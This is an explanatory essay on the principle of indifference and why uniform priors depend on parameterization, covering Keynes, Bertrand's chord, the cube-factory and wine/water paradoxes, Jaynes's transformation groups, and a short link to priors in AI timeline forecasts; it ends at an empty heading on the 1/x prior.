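# The principle of indifference and why uniform priors depend on parameterization

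## The principle of indifference and the meaning of "uniform"

The principle of indifference assigns equal probabilities to a set of possibilities when one has no reason to favour any of them over the others. For example, it assigns 1/6 to each face of an ordinary die and 1/52 to each card's being on top of a shuffled deck. Older books call it the principle of insufficient reason, or of non-sufficient reason. The result is a prior, which is a probability distribution that someone holds before taking the evidence in question into account.

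The rule gives clear answers when there are a few symmetric cases, but it runs into difficulty with quantities that vary continuously, such as a length, a date or a growth rate. The natural extension to these is a uniform (or flat) prior, which gives intervals of equal length equal probability. But most quantities can reasonably be described in more than one way, as the size of a cube can be described by its side length or its volume, and a distribution that is flat over one description is usually not flat over another. The probabilities therefore depend on the choice of description, called the parameterization. Writers on probability have argued over this since the nineteenth century. It also affects forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive and how fast it will then improve, since some of these start from a flat prior over years, computing effort or growth rates.

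### Equally possible cases

The classical version of the rule comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, published in French in 1814 and in English in 1902, he defined probability as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of all possible cases. The definition requires the cases to be equally possible, which Laplace explained as meaning that we are "equally undecided" about them. One of his examples has three urns, A, B and C, one full of black balls and two full of white. Someone who does not know which urn is which gives probability 1/3 to drawing a black ball from urn C. If they learn that urn A holds only white balls, they change the probability to 1/2, although only their information has changed and the urns are the same.

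Each of a die's six faces has probability 1/6. Two dice have 36 combinations, and one is a pair of ones, so that pair has probability 1/36. Four of the 52 cards in a shuffled deck are aces, so the top card is an ace with probability 4/52, or 1/13. The shuffle matters because a new deck comes in a fixed order, and a person who knows that order has a reason to expect one card rather than another.

The philosopher of science John D. Norton points out that these examples rest on more than ignorance. A die is a cube and people throw it hard, so there are physical reasons to expect each face equally often. Norton's *Problems for Probability* contrasts two tossed coins with two coins on display. The viewer doesn't know how the displayed coins were arranged, and a collector may well have turned them to show one head and one tail. The principle of indifference extends the phrase "no reason to favour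 one over the other" from the tossed coins to cases where the physical reasons are missing.

Even with coins, one must be careful about which cases to treat as equally possible. Laplace asked for the probability of at least one head in two throws. There are four equally possible sequences, and three contain a head, so the answer is 3/4. The mathematician d'Alembert had counted three cases (a head on the first throw, a tail then a head, two tails) and got 2/3. Laplace replied that a head on the first throw has probability 1/2 and each of the other cases 1/4, so d'Alembert's three cases were not equally possible.

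The economist John Maynard Keynes named the principle of indifference. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), he wrote that if we know of no reason to assert one of several alternatives about a subject rather than another, the alternatives are equally probable relative to that knowledge. He immediately gave a counterexample. If nobody has seen a book's cover, and we treat "red" and "not red" as equally probable, then red has probability 1/2. The same argument gives 1/2 to black and 1/2 to blue, so three exclusive colours have a total probability of 3/2.

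Keynes concluded that the principle applies only to alternatives that, as far as we know, do not split into further alternatives of the same kind. "The die shows a four" meets this condition, but "not red" does not, because it splits into black, blue and the rest. A range of values on a continuous scale never meets it, since any range contains two smaller ranges. Keynes accepted that his restriction therefore rules out applying the principle to a great many physical and geometrical quantities.

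The principle of indifference can also give conflicting probabilities when the number of possibilities is finite. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, consider a sequence of 1,000 black and white balls. If every proportion of black balls is equally likely, the probability that the proportion is between 45% and 55% is about 10%. If each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences is equally likely, that probability is above 99%, because far more sequences have about 500 black balls than have nearly none. Keynes, discussing a similar example with an urn, held that only indifference over the individual arrangements was legitimate, because we have relevant knowledge that a proportion of one half can come about in more ways than a proportion of one quarter.

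### Probability density

A flat prior over a continuous quantity assigns probability to intervals rather than counting cases, because there are infinitely many values and each would get probability zero. A probability density, p(x), is the probability per unit of x. The probability of an interval is the area under p(x) over that interval, and the total area is 1.

Orloff and Bloom (2022), in *Continuous Random Variables*, compare probability density to the density of a metal rod, measured in kilograms per metre, that varies along the rod's length. The rod's density at a point is not a mass, and only a stretch of rod has mass. Likewise, a probability density is not a probability and can exceed 1. For example, a flat density of 3 between 0 and 1/3 has a total area of 1, and the interval from 0.1 to 0.2 has probability 3 × 0.1 = 0.3.

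A density is probability per unit of the chosen variable, such as per centimetre or per year, so changing the variable changes the density.

### The change-of-variables rule

Let y be a function of x that always rises or always falls, so that each value of y belongs to exactly one value of x. Take a very short interval of x, of width |dx|. While x runs through it, y runs through a matching interval of width |dy|. The statement that x lies in the one interval and the statement that y lies in the other are true in exactly the same circumstances, so they must have the same probability:

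p(y) |dy| = p(x) |dx|

Dividing both sides by |dy| gives the change-of-variables rule:

p(y) = p(x) |dx/dy|

Here p means the density over y on the left and the density over x on the right. The new density equals the old density at the matching point, multiplied by the amount of x per unit of y. The density falls where the function stretches the scale, because the same probability covers a longer piece of y, and rises where the function compresses it.

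A probability lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare derives the same formula from cumulative probabilities, which explains the absolute value. If y rises with x, the probability that y is below some value equals the probability that x is below the matching value, and differentiating both sides with respect to y gives p(x) dx/dy. If y falls as x rises, y is below a value when x is above the matching value, so differentiating introduces a minus sign, which cancels the negative sign of dx/dy.

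No such factor appears when the number of cases is finite. *Change of Continuous Random Variable*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Maryland, shows this with a die whose faces are painted with the squares 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and 36 instead of the numbers 1 to 6. Every face still has probability 1/6, because relabelling separate cases doesn't change their probabilities. On a continuous scale, relabelling changes the widths of the intervals, and a flat prior assigns probability in proportion to width.

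### Changes that keep a prior flat and changes that do not

If p(x) is constant, the rule makes p(y) constant only when dx/dy is also constant, which means that y plotted against x is a straight line. The Maryland notes give the example y = ax + b with a positive. When x is uniform between 0 and 1, y is uniform between b and a + b, with density 1/a. A flat prior therefore stays flat when the units or starting point change. For example, a prior that is flat in centimetres is also flat in inches, and one that is flat over "years from now" is also flat over calendar dates.

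Squaring does not preserve uniformity. If x is uniform between 0 and 1 and y = x², the density of y is 1/(2√y), which is 5 at y = 0.01 and 0.5 at y = 1. Half the probability lies below y = 0.25, because x² is below 0.25 whenever x is below 0.5.

Taking a reciprocal also makes a flat prior uneven. In an example from another MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, a runner sets a treadmill to a random speed, uniform between 5 and 10 kilometres per hour, and runs 10 kilometres. The time in hours is 10 divided by the speed, so it lies between 1 and 2. Its probability density is 2/y², which is four times as high at one hour as at two. The run takes less than an hour and a half if the speed is above 6.67 kilometres per hour, which has probability 2/3. A flat prior over the time would make that probability 1/2. Keynes used the same relation with a substance whose specific volume (volume per unit of mass) lies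 between 1 and 3. Its physical density is the reciprocal, so it lies between 1/3 and 1. Indifference over specific volume splits the probability evenly at a volume of 2, while indifference over density splits it evenly at a density of 2/3, which is a volume of 1.5.

Taking logarithms also makes a uniform distribution non-uniform. The Cambridge lecture notes *Continuous random variables* show that if x is uniform between 0 and 1, then y = −ln x has the density e⁻ʸ, which falls as y increases from 0.

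Rathmanner and Hutter turn this into a test for any rule that produces priors. A rule passes if applying it directly to the new variable gives the same prior as applying it to the old variable and converting the result with the change-of-variables formula. The principle of indifference fails this test for an unknown θ between 0 and 1 with new variable √θ, because applying it directly to √θ gives a density of 1, while converting the uniform prior on θ gives a density of 2√θ.

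Ignorance gives no help in choosing which variable should have the flat prior, so it cannot support the defense that the variable in hand is the right one. *Three Lectures on Probability and Statistics* (2016) makes this point with a question: a person with only vague knowledge of θ has equally vague knowledge of 1/θ and of log θ, so why not take those as uniform?

### A quantity between 1 and 100

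Suppose we know only that a quantity x lies between 1 and 100. How probable is it that x is below 10?

Under a uniform prior, the probability that x lies between 1 and 10 is the length of that interval divided by the length of the whole range, 9/99, or about 9%. The other common choice is a log-uniform prior, which is flat over the logarithm of x, so each factor of ten gets equal probability. The range from 1 to 100 contains two factors of ten, 1 to 10 and 10 to 100, so the probability is 50%. The change-of-variables rule gives the density of this prior over x as 1/(x ln 100), which is a hundred times higher at 1 than at 100.

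Keynes wrote down the general form of the disagreement. For a rising function f, a prior flat over f(x) gives the interval from c to d, within a range from a to b, the probability (f(d) − f(c)) / (f(b) − f(a)). Different choices of f give the following results for the same unknown:

| Prior flat over | Probability that x is below 10 | Median of x | Probability that x is above 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
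| x² | 1% | 70.7 | 75% |
| x (uniform) | 9% | 50.5 | 51% |
| log x (log-uniform) | 50% | 10 | 15% |
| 1/x | 91% | 2.0 | 1% |

Nothing about x differs between the rows. Keynes noted that one can divide a range at any point and make the two parts equally probable by choosing a suitable function.

The probabilities also depend on the limits of the range, and the effect differs between priors. Raising the upper limit from 100 to 1,000 reduces the probability of a value below 10 from 9% to 0.9% under the uniform prior, and from 50% to 33% under the log-uniform prior. Lowering the bottom limit from 1 to 0.01, while keeping the upper limit at 100, raises the probability only from 9% to 10% under the uniform prior, but from 50% to 75% under the log-uniform prior, because three of the range's four factors of ten now lie below 10.

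### Flat priors and the quantities in AI forecasts

The statistician Christian Robert (2010), in *Reading Keynes' Treatise on Probability*, agrees with Keynes that indifference is inconsistent under a non-linear change of variable. But he thinks the old dispute has lost much of its interest, since statisticians now treat priors as reference tools for handling data, not as statements of objective probability. That is reasonable when data are plentiful, because they usually outweigh the prior. Forecasters of advanced AI have no past arrivals of it to count, but they still need a starting distribution. A flat prior is an obvious choice because it is easy to state and seems to favour no particular outcome.

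Laplace had already taken this step for an unknown chance, which he supposed equally likely to have any value from zero to one. His rule of succession for repeated events follows from this assumption.

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, often given as a probability for each year. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step such as an addition or multiplication. Forecasters usually count such large numbers in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. For example, 10²⁷ FLOP is three OOMs more than 10²⁴. A prior that is flat over OOMs of compute is a log-uniform prior over FLOP.

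Better methods let developers get the same performance from less computation. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. If a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP performs as well as one that would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP with base-year methods, the gain is a factor of ten and the effective compute is 10²⁶ FLOP.

If a quantity grows as e^(gt), where t is time, its growth rate is g and its doubling time is (ln 2)/g, or about 0.69/g. A growth rate of 0.69 per year means doubling about every year, and a rate of 1.38 per year means doubling about every six months. Growth rate and doubling time are reciprocals apart from a constant, like speed and running time on the treadmill, so a prior cannot be uniform over both. These quantities matter most in models of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research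 ability to far beyond it.

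## Three paradoxes: the cube factory, wine and water, and Bertrand's chord

A flat prior's dependence on scale becomes a contradiction if ignorance alone is supposed to fix the probabilities. The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand collected several examples in his textbook *Calcul des probabilités* in the late 1880s. Cufaro Petroni (2018) retells one of the simplest in *Thou shalt not say "at random" in vain*. Someone picks a number at random between 0 and 100. With a flat prior over the number, the probability that it is above 50 is 1/2. But the number is above 50 exactly when its square is above 2,500, and a flat prior over the square, which lies between 0 and 10,000, gives a probability of 3/4.

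### The cube factory

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen makes the same point in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989) with a factory that produces iron cubes with sides of up to 2 cm. If we know nothing else about the factory, what is the probability that a cube has a side of at most 1 cm?

If a cube's side is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2 cm, the probability that it is at most 1 cm is 1/2. These cubes are exactly the ones with a face area of at most 1 cm². Face area ranges up to 4 cm², so a uniform prior over area gives a probability of 1/4. They are also exactly the ones with a volume of at most 1 cm³, and volume ranges up to 8 cm³, so a uniform prior over volume gives 1/8.

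By the change-of-variables rule, a flat prior over volume has the density 3L²/8 over the side L, which is four times as high at 2 cm as at 1 cm. Someone who adopts this prior therefore expects large cubes without any evidence that favours them. A flat prior over the side is also uneven over volume, where its density is four times as high at 1 cm³ as at 8 cm³.

More generally, a prior that is flat over the nth power of the side gives the small cubes a probability of (1/2)ⁿ, so one can get any answer between 0 and 1 by choosing n.

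A defender of the principle might say that the side is the basic quantity and that we calculate area and volume from it. But someone who weighs the cubes would find weight just as basic, and for solid iron a flat prior over weight is a flat prior over volume. Facts about the factory could help. If a worker sets the side length on a dial, for example, the side would be a sensible place to start. Van Fraassen accepts that such information might help, but he points out that the principle was supposed to supply an answer without it.

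### Wine and water

Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, finds a weakness in many of these examples. The competing descriptions differ in some way, so a defender of the principle can hope that a special feature of one makes it the right description to apply the principle to. Norton thinks this hope is far-fetched. An example from the mathematician Richard von Mises, with carefully chosen numbers, removes it altogether.

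A glass contains a mixture of wine and water. We know only that the ratio of wine to water lies between 1/3 and 3. What is the probability that there is at most twice as much wine as water?

Suppose first that wine/water is uniform. The range has length 3 − 1/3 = 8/3, and the part up to 2 has length 2 − 1/3 = 5/3. The probability that the ratio is at most 2 is therefore 5/8, or 62.5%.

Now suppose that the ratio of water to wine is uniformly distributed. This ratio also lies between 1/3 and 3, and there is at most twice as much wine as water when the ratio is at least 1/2. That part of the range has length 3 − 1/2 = 5/2, and the full range has length 8/3, so the probability is (5/2)/(8/3) = 15/16, or about 94%.

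The ratio of wine to water and its inverse are equally natural ways to describe the mixture. Both have the same range, and taking the reciprocal of either gives the other. Any argument for a uniform prior on wine/water becomes an equally good argument for a uniform prior on water/wine if we swap the words "wine" and "water".

Norton notes that von Mises originally let the ratio run from 1 to 2, so its inverse ran from 1/2 to 1 and the different ranges distinguished the two descriptions. Wider limits increase the disagreement. In van Fraassen's version, the glass holds 10 cc of liquid with at least 1 cc of each kind, so both ratios lie between 1/9 and 9. The probability that at least half of the liquid is water is then 1/10 if wine/water is uniform and 9/10 if water/wine is.

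Norton goes further than saying that the two answers conflict. He argues that an ignorant person should have the same distribution over both ratios, since their descriptions are exactly alike, and no flat prior allows this. When the ratios lie between 1/3 and 3, a flat prior over wine/water gives a probability of 3/4 that there is more wine than water, while a flat prior over water/wine gives 3/4 that there is more water. A person with no reason to favour either liquid should say 1/2, so neither ratio should have a flat prior.

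One could use a uniform prior over wine's share of the total, which lies between 1/4 and 3/4. Water's share is one minus wine's share, so its prior is uniform too, and the probability of more wine than water is 1/2, as it should be. The answer to the original question is then 5/6, or about 83%. But many other priors also treat the two liquids alike. The log-uniform prior over the ratio, for example, gives about 82%. In the glass with limits of 1/9 and 9, the same two priors give 71% and 66%. Treating wine and water alike therefore rules out a uniform prior over either ratio but doesn't determine which of the remaining priors to use.

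### Bertrand's chord

A chord is a straight line that joins two points on a circle. If an equilateral triangle is drawn inside the circle with its corners on the circumference, how likely is a randomly drawn chord to be longer than one of the triangle's sides? Bertrand asked how likely it is to be shorter, but most later writers reverse the question.

Let the circle have radius 1. Each side of the triangle then has length √3 and is 1/2 from the centre. A chord at distance d from the centre has length 2√(1 − d²), so it is longer than the triangle's side exactly when d is less than 1/2.

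One way to draw the chord is to choose two endpoints at random on the circumference. Because the circle looks the same from every point, we can turn the triangle until one of its corners sits at the first endpoint. The corners divide the circumference into three equal arcs. The chord is longer than the triangle's side exactly when the second endpoint falls on the arc opposite the first endpoint, which has probability 1/3.

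Another way is to choose a direction for the chord and then choose its distance from the centre uniformly between 0 and 1, where 1 is the circle's radius. The chord is longer than the side of the inscribed equilateral triangle if this distance is less than 1/2, so the probability is 1/2.

Finally, one can choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. Each point other than the centre is the midpoint of exactly one chord, so the midpoint determines the chord. The long chords have their midpoints inside a smaller circle of radius 1/2. Its area is π/4, and the area of the whole circle is π, so the probability of a long chord is 1/4.

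We can compare the methods by working out the density that each gives to the distance d:

| What is uniform | Density over d | Probability that the chord is longer |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoints on the circumference | 2/(π√(1 − d²)) | 1/3 |
| Distance along a radius | 1 | 1/2 |
| Midpoint inside the circle | 2d | 1/4 |

Choosing midpoints uniformly makes chords near the centre rare because there is little area there. Cufaro Petroni checks that the mathematics is consistent by converting the uniform midpoint into a distance and a direction. The distance is no longer uniform, and repeating the second method's calculation with the converted density gives 1/4 instead of 1/2. He concludes that probability theory contains no contradiction. Each solution uses a different distribution, and the phrase "at random" obscures the difference.

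None of the three answers to Bertrand's chord problem is obviously right, because a set of chords has no natural size. Shackel (2007) explains in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* that a flat prior needs some way of measuring how large a set of possibilities is. An interval has a length, but to measure a set of chords, one must match them with something measurable, such as pairs of points or midpoints, and use the length or area of that. There are infinitely many ways to do this.

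Shackel does think that one of the three answers, the one from the midpoint method, can be ruled out. All diameters have the same midpoint, the centre, so under this method they together have probability zero. He objects that the diameters are too large a family of chords for that. The objection seems weak, because the diameters also have probability zero under the other two methods. The probability is zero that a uniformly distributed distance from the centre is exactly 0, or that a random second endpoint falls exactly opposite the first.

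### The argument against the principle, premise by premise

All three examples support the same argument against the principle of indifference. For the cube factory, it goes as follows:

1. The principle applies to each description. We have no reason to favour one range of side lengths over another of equal width, and no reason to favour one range of volumes over another of equal width.
2. The descriptions are equivalent. A cube has a side of at most 1 cm in exactly the cases where it has a volume of at most 1 cm³.
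3. Equivalent descriptions deserve equal probabilities.
4. The results contradict each other, because the principle gives 1/2 under one description and 1/8 under the other.

The two numbers are simple arithmetic, so a defender has to reject something earlier in the argument, or something that it leaves unstated.

Many defenders deny that the principle applies to every description. Bertrand himself held that it does not apply to infinitely many cases at all, since an instruction to choose "at random" among them is incomplete. Keynes's restriction excluded ranges of values, but he tried to keep the principle for some geometrical cases. *A Treatise on Probability* proposes cutting a line into a finite number of equal intervals and treating them as the equally probable alternatives. Keynes thought this would not work for specific volume, which has no definite unit for marking off equal ranges.

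In *Mr Keynes on Probability*, Ramsey (1922) objected that the proposal brings back the contradiction. If a substance has a density between 1 and 3, treating equal intervals of density as equally probable makes 1 to 2 as probable as 2 to 3. Its specific volume lies between 1/3 and 1, and treating equal intervals of specific volume as equally probable makes a density of 1 to 1.5 as probable as one of 1.5 to 3. Both can hold only if a density between 1.5 and 2 has probability zero. Keynes's rule does not explain why equal intervals are legitimate on a line but not on a scale of density.

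Other defenders still apply the principle to continuous quantities, but only under the description that the problem's symmetries single out. The physicist E. T. Jaynes used this approach to defend the answer 1/2 for the chord.

Others reply that the descriptions are not equivalent, which is most plausible for the chord. Keynes argued that each solution treats the chord as the limit of a thin area with a different shape (a narrow triangle when one endpoint is fixed, a strip with parallel sides when the direction is fixed). He therefore thought the three answers belonged to three different problems. The philosopher Louis Marinoff later defended a similar view, that each way of generating a chord defines a separate problem with its own correct answer.

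Van Fraassen objects that this gives up the principle, which was supposed to apply when nobody has told us which quantity is uniform. It has no use if someone must tell us first. Shackel adds that not knowing how a person will choose the chord is more ignorance of the kind the principle was meant to handle. Asking for a more detailed question also does little to resolve the cube and wine paradoxes. "At most twice as much wine as water" and "at least half as much water as wine" describe the same glasses, and no further detail about the question will distinguish them.

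Another response is to deny that equivalent descriptions deserve equal probabilities, at least in the form the argument needs. In *Defusing Bertrand's paradox* (2015), Zalán Gyenis and Miklós Rédei reject a requirement they call labelling invariance, which is roughly that a flat prior over one description should match a flat prior over any relabelled version. They argue that rejecting it does not make an event's probability depend on its name. Without the requirement, the flat priors over side length and over volume are two separate models of the factory. Gyenis and Rédei also concede that no version of the principle of indifference can ensure that its probabilities describe or predict what happens. This fits scientific practice, where people test models against data, but it gives little help to someone who has to choose between the two models before seeing any cubes.

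Norton rejects the argument's unstated assumption that a state of ignorance must be a probability distribution. He keeps the principle of indifference but drops the requirement that degrees of belief add like probabilities. On his account, a completely ignorant person holds the same degree of belief in everything that may or may not be true, including any combination of outcomes. They believe "the side is at most 1 cm" and "the side is at most 1.5 cm" equally, even though the second covers more cases. No contradiction follows, because their degrees of belief don't have to sum to one. However, these degrees of belief are not numbers, so one cannot use them to calculate odds or expected values.

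The remaining option is to accept the argument. Van Fraassen regards it as settled that the principle does not fix a unique probability. Shackel reached a similar conclusion about the unrestricted principle in 2007, arguing that none of the proposed solutions to the chord problem works. The dispute continues, and Shackel (2024) returns to it in the book *Bertrand's paradox and the principle of indifference*.

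### Partitions, scales and procedures

These paradoxes can arise from three different causes, so a remedy for one may not help with another, although people often treat them as versions of one problem.

The first cause is a choice between partitions, which are ways of dividing the possibilities into separate cases. It can arise even with finitely many cases. Keynes imagined someone who knows nothing about the sizes or populations of countries and wonders where a man lives. By the principle of indifference, the man is as likely to live in Great Britain as in France, and as likely to live in Ireland as in France. By the same principle, he is as likely to live in the British Isles as in France, although the British Isles consist of Great Britain and Ireland. If these places are the only possibilities, France has probability 1/3 when we count Great Britain and Ireland separately and 1/2 when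 we count them together.

Keynes took another example from the German writer Johannes von Kries. Two cards from different packs lie face down, and someone turns over a black one. What is the probability that the other is black? If each card is equally likely to be black or red, whatever the other is, the answer is 1/2. But one could instead give equal probability to "both black", "both red" and "one of each". Turning over a black card rules out "both red", and a black card is twice as likely to turn up if both cards are black as if only one is, so the answer is 2/3.

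The trouble in these examples comes from merging or splitting cases. Relabelling the cases, as with the die painted with squares, would change nothing. Keynes pointed out that the principle applies to countries without contradiction if we define "country" so that no country contains another. This remedy works only if the possibilities have a finest division and we know what it is.

The cubes and the wine illustrate the second cause, a non-linear change of scale. Norton sees a common structure here because a new scale also regroups the outcomes, so one interval of the new ratio can cover two equal intervals of the old one. But a continuous scale has no smallest intervals, so we can't settle the matter by counting them. We have no reason to prefer one scale, and clarifying the question doesn't give us one, because it is already clear which cubes and mixtures we are asking about.

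The third cause is an incomplete description of the random procedure, as in "Draw a chord at random", which leaves out how to draw it. If we spin a pointer twice at the centre of the circle and join the two stopping points, the probability of a long chord is 1/3. If we instead choose the chord's midpoint at random from the disc, with equal chances for equal areas, the probability is 1/4. Each answer is correct for its own procedure.

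Buffon's needle problem shows how much the procedure can matter. Someone drops a needle on a floor marked with parallel lines, one needle-length apart. If the position of the needle's centre and its angle are both uniform, it crosses a line with probability 2/π, or about 64%. Cufaro Petroni describes the needle by the distances of its two ends from one of the lines, makes that pair uniform over its possible values, and gets 1/2. Van Fraassen reports that people have carried out the experiment several times and that their results agree very well with Buffon's calculation of 2/π. The experiments support the first distribution because of how thrown needles fall, whereas ignorance about the needle is compatible with either description.

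Asking about the procedure can also help with the other examples, if a suitable procedure exists. An inspector could visit the factory and learn whether its machines measure out lengths or weights of iron. But if someone filled a single glass out of sight, there may be no repeatable process to examine, and we would still have to choose a prior for the mixture.

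## Replies that look for a symmetry or a better-posed question

Bertrand wrote that none of his three answers to the chord problem was false and none was exact, because the question was badly posed. According to Shackel, this diagnosis leaves exactly two ways to resolve the paradox. One, the distinction strategy, is to treat the question as a mixture of several problems, each with its own answer. The other, the well-posing strategy, is to treat it as a single problem and look for something, such as a symmetry, that determines the answer.

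Marinoff's view that each way of generating a chord defines a separate problem is an example of the distinction strategy, which Shackel rejects altogether. Shackel also thinks that the best-known attempt at well-posing, by Jaynes, fails, and he sees no reason to expect a better one, but he accepts that the well-posing strategy may not be conclusively refutable. If it worked, well-posing would achieve more than the distinction strategy, since it would give a probability to someone who has no idea how the chord was drawn.

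### Jaynes's argument for one half

In *The Well-Posed Problem*, Jaynes (1973) agreed with the critics that our intuitions about which events are equally likely are unreliable. He proposed applying indifference to whole problems instead, so that we assign the same probabilities in any two problems that leave us in the same state of knowledge.

He called this the method of transformation groups. A transformation here is a change to something the problem leaves unstated. For example, a question about poker hands doesn't give the order of the cards before the shuffle. Changing that order gives a problem about which we know just as much, so the answer must stay the same. This requirement leads to the usual probabilities for poker hands.

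Jaynes restated Bertrand's problem as one about long straws thrown onto a circle on the floor. He argued that the answer must not depend on the circle's size, its position or the direction from which we view it, because the problem doesn't mention any of these.

**Rotation.** Two observers who face different directions have the same information. The probability density of the chord's midpoint therefore can't depend on its direction from the centre, but it can depend on its distance. All three of Bertrand's answers meet this requirement.

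**Scale.** Let the circle have radius 1, and let G(d) be the probability that a straw that crosses it passes within a distance d of the centre. Now draw a smaller circle of radius a around the same centre. Every straw that crosses the small circle also crosses the large one. Among the straws that cross the small circle, the proportion that pass within a distance ad of the centre is G(ad)/G(a). But someone who looks only at the small circle faces the original problem on a smaller scale, so this proportion must equal G(d):

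G(ad) / G(a) = G(d)

The solutions are the powers G(d) = d^q, where q is any positive number. A chord is longer than the triangle's side when d is less than 1/2, so the probability of a long chord is (1/2)^q. A uniform distance corresponds to q = 1 and a uniform midpoint to q = 2, so 1/2 and 1/4 both remain possible.

A distribution of straws that gives the answer 1/3 for one circle gives a different answer for a smaller circle inside it. If straws crossed the large circle at uniformly distributed endpoints, a third of the chords would be longer than the side of its inscribed equilateral triangle. In a concentric circle of half the radius, about 48% of the chords formed by the same straws would be longer than the side of the smaller triangle.

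**Translation.** Sliding the circle a short way across the floor changes the distances of all straws pointing in a given direction by the same amount, if distances are counted as positive on one side of the centre and negative on the other. A narrow band of these straws keeps its width but ends up at a different distance from the centre. Its probability must stay the same, so the density can't depend on distance. The density over d is qd^(q−1), which is constant only when q = 1, so the probability of a long chord is 1/2.

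Jaynes noted that translation invariance alone gives this result. Scale invariance then serves as a check, because the problem would have had no solution if the two requirements had conflicted.

Jaynes also tested the answer with a colleague, Charles Tyler. Standing over a circle five inches in diameter, they threw broom straws at it until 128 had landed across it. The chord lengths closely matched the predicted distribution. Jaynes explained why a prediction based on ignorance should match the experiment. To get any other distribution, the thrower would have to produce different distributions on neighbouring circles, which takes more skill than a person has who can't be sure of hitting the circle.

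### Other procedures with the same symmetries

Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, accepts the calculation for straws but denies that it follows from the symmetries alone. Using a symmetry requires writing it as an equation, and the right equation depends on how someone selects the chord. For example, when the circle slides under a thrown straw, the straw stays in place and makes a new chord with a new midpoint.

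Suppose instead that each straw is stuck on a dart and can turn around it. A person throws the dart into the circle and then turns the straw until the dart is at the midpoint of the chord. If the circle slides, the dart stays where it is and still marks the midpoint, but the person has to turn the straw to a new angle, which changes the chord. Translation invariance then requires patches of floor with equal area inside the circle to have equal probability. This means q = 2, and the probability of a long chord is 1/4.

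Drory gets a probability of 1/3 by using a spinner to choose the chord. A person spins a pointer at the centre of the circle, walks to the circumference in the direction it points, and spins again to choose the chord's direction. The two unknowns are angles, which don't depend on the size of the circle, so scale invariance no longer rules out any distribution for them. But the problem leaves unspecified which way the person faces before each spin. If that direction makes no difference, both angles must be uniformly distributed.

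He tested this answer by standing a pointed stick upright on the edge of a circle and letting it fall. In 700 attempts, the stick fell across the circle 363 times, and 123 of these chords (34%) were longer than the triangle's side. If the probability were 1/2, the expected number would be about 181.

Each experiment therefore matched its own calculation. The straw-throwing experiment confirmed Jaynes's description of thrown straws, but it couldn't establish that "at random" means "by throwing straws". Shackel had already objected that introducing a physical procedure changes the question.

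A defender of Jaynes could reply that Drory's procedures all use the position of the circle, while a person could throw straws blindfolded. This difference makes the straws a good model when the line is placed without regard to the circle. However, Bertrand asked about a chord drawn in a circle, and people who draw chords can usually see the circle.

Drory still finds the method useful once we know the procedure. With thrown straws, for example, nobody chooses the midpoint directly, so it is hard to see which variable should be uniform, but the symmetries of the throw determine it.

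### An average over all ways of choosing

If we don't know the procedure, we could try averaging over all possible procedures. Shackel called this metaindifference and argued that it fails. Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi (2014), in *Solving the hard problem of Bertrand's paradox*, defend a version that combines Shackel's two strategies. They first identify the object being randomized, which could be a straight line, a pair of points on the circumference, or a midpoint. They call this the easy problem. The hard problem is to define "at random" for that object, which they do by averaging over every possible way of selecting it.

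For a straight line, such as a thrown stick, they measure the distance x across the circle at right angles to the stick, from 0 at one edge to 2 at the other. They divide this range into n equal cells. Each way of tossing the stick spreads the probability evenly over some of the cells. There are 2ⁿ − 1 ways, since each cell is either included or not and at least one must be included.

With two cells, there are three possible selections: the left cell only, the right cell only, or both. The left cell has probability 1, 0 and 1/2 respectively, so its average probability is 1/2. With n cells, each has an average probability of 1/n, because swapping any two cells only reorders the list of selections. As the cells become narrower, the average approaches a uniform prior over x, which gives a probability of 1/2 for a long chord. With enough narrow cells, these selections can approximate any distribution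 over x.

The same method gives 1/3 for a pair of points and 1/4 for a midpoint. Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi think different objects should have different answers, so they don't regard this as a return of the paradox. If someone first picks one of the three objects at random, the probability of a long chord is the average of the three answers, 13/36 (about 36%).

The weak point is the assumption of equal cells, because which cells are equal depends on the scale. If we divided the square of the stick's distance from the centre into equal cells, the same average would give 1/4. In the cube factory, equal cells of side length would give 1/2, and equal cells of volume would give 1/8. Averaging over all the distributions on a scale gives the uniform distribution on that scale, so we still need a reason to choose the scale.

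### What rotation alone allows

In *The Principles of Probability*, Swanson (2024) works out what indifference requires if we don't add a procedure. He builds a formal logic that represents background knowledge as a list of sentences. If exchanging some of the names in those sentences leaves the information in the list unchanged, his version of the principle requires all the probabilities to stay the same too.

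Symmetry gives a uniform distribution for a point on the circumference of a circle, because every rotation leaves the background knowledge unchanged. For a point on a rod, it requires only that the distribution look the same when we exchange the two ends. The distribution needn't be uniform, because the middle of the rod differs from a point near one end and no symmetry makes them equally likely.

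For Bertrand's chord, the principle requires only rotational symmetry. Swanson proves that the probability of a long chord can then be any number from 0 to 1. A distribution gives probability p if it places the chord's midpoint within half a radius of the centre with probability p and chooses the midpoint's direction uniformly. Rotating the circle doesn't change the midpoint's distance from the centre, so this distribution is symmetric for every p.

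His circle has no stated size or position either, but this adds no further restriction, because he describes the chord's position relative to the circle and the chord therefore moves and scales with it. Jaynes got a unique answer because his straws stayed in place on the floor while the circle moved.

Swanson also shows that defining a second quantity can change what his principle implies about the first. Suppose we know only that a number c lies between 0 and 1. His principle places no restriction on c's distribution. But if we also define d = 1 − c, we can exchange c and d without changing what we know about them, so c is as likely to be below 1/2 as above it.

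But we could have defined d as 1 − 2c when c is at most 1/3, and as (1 − c)/2 otherwise. Applying this function twice also returns the original number, so c and d are again exchangeable, but the probability that c is at most 1/3 is now 1/2. According to Swanson, once we add d to the problem, we can no longer tell which of the two numbers was the original, so defining d has changed the background knowledge.

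### The 1/x prior

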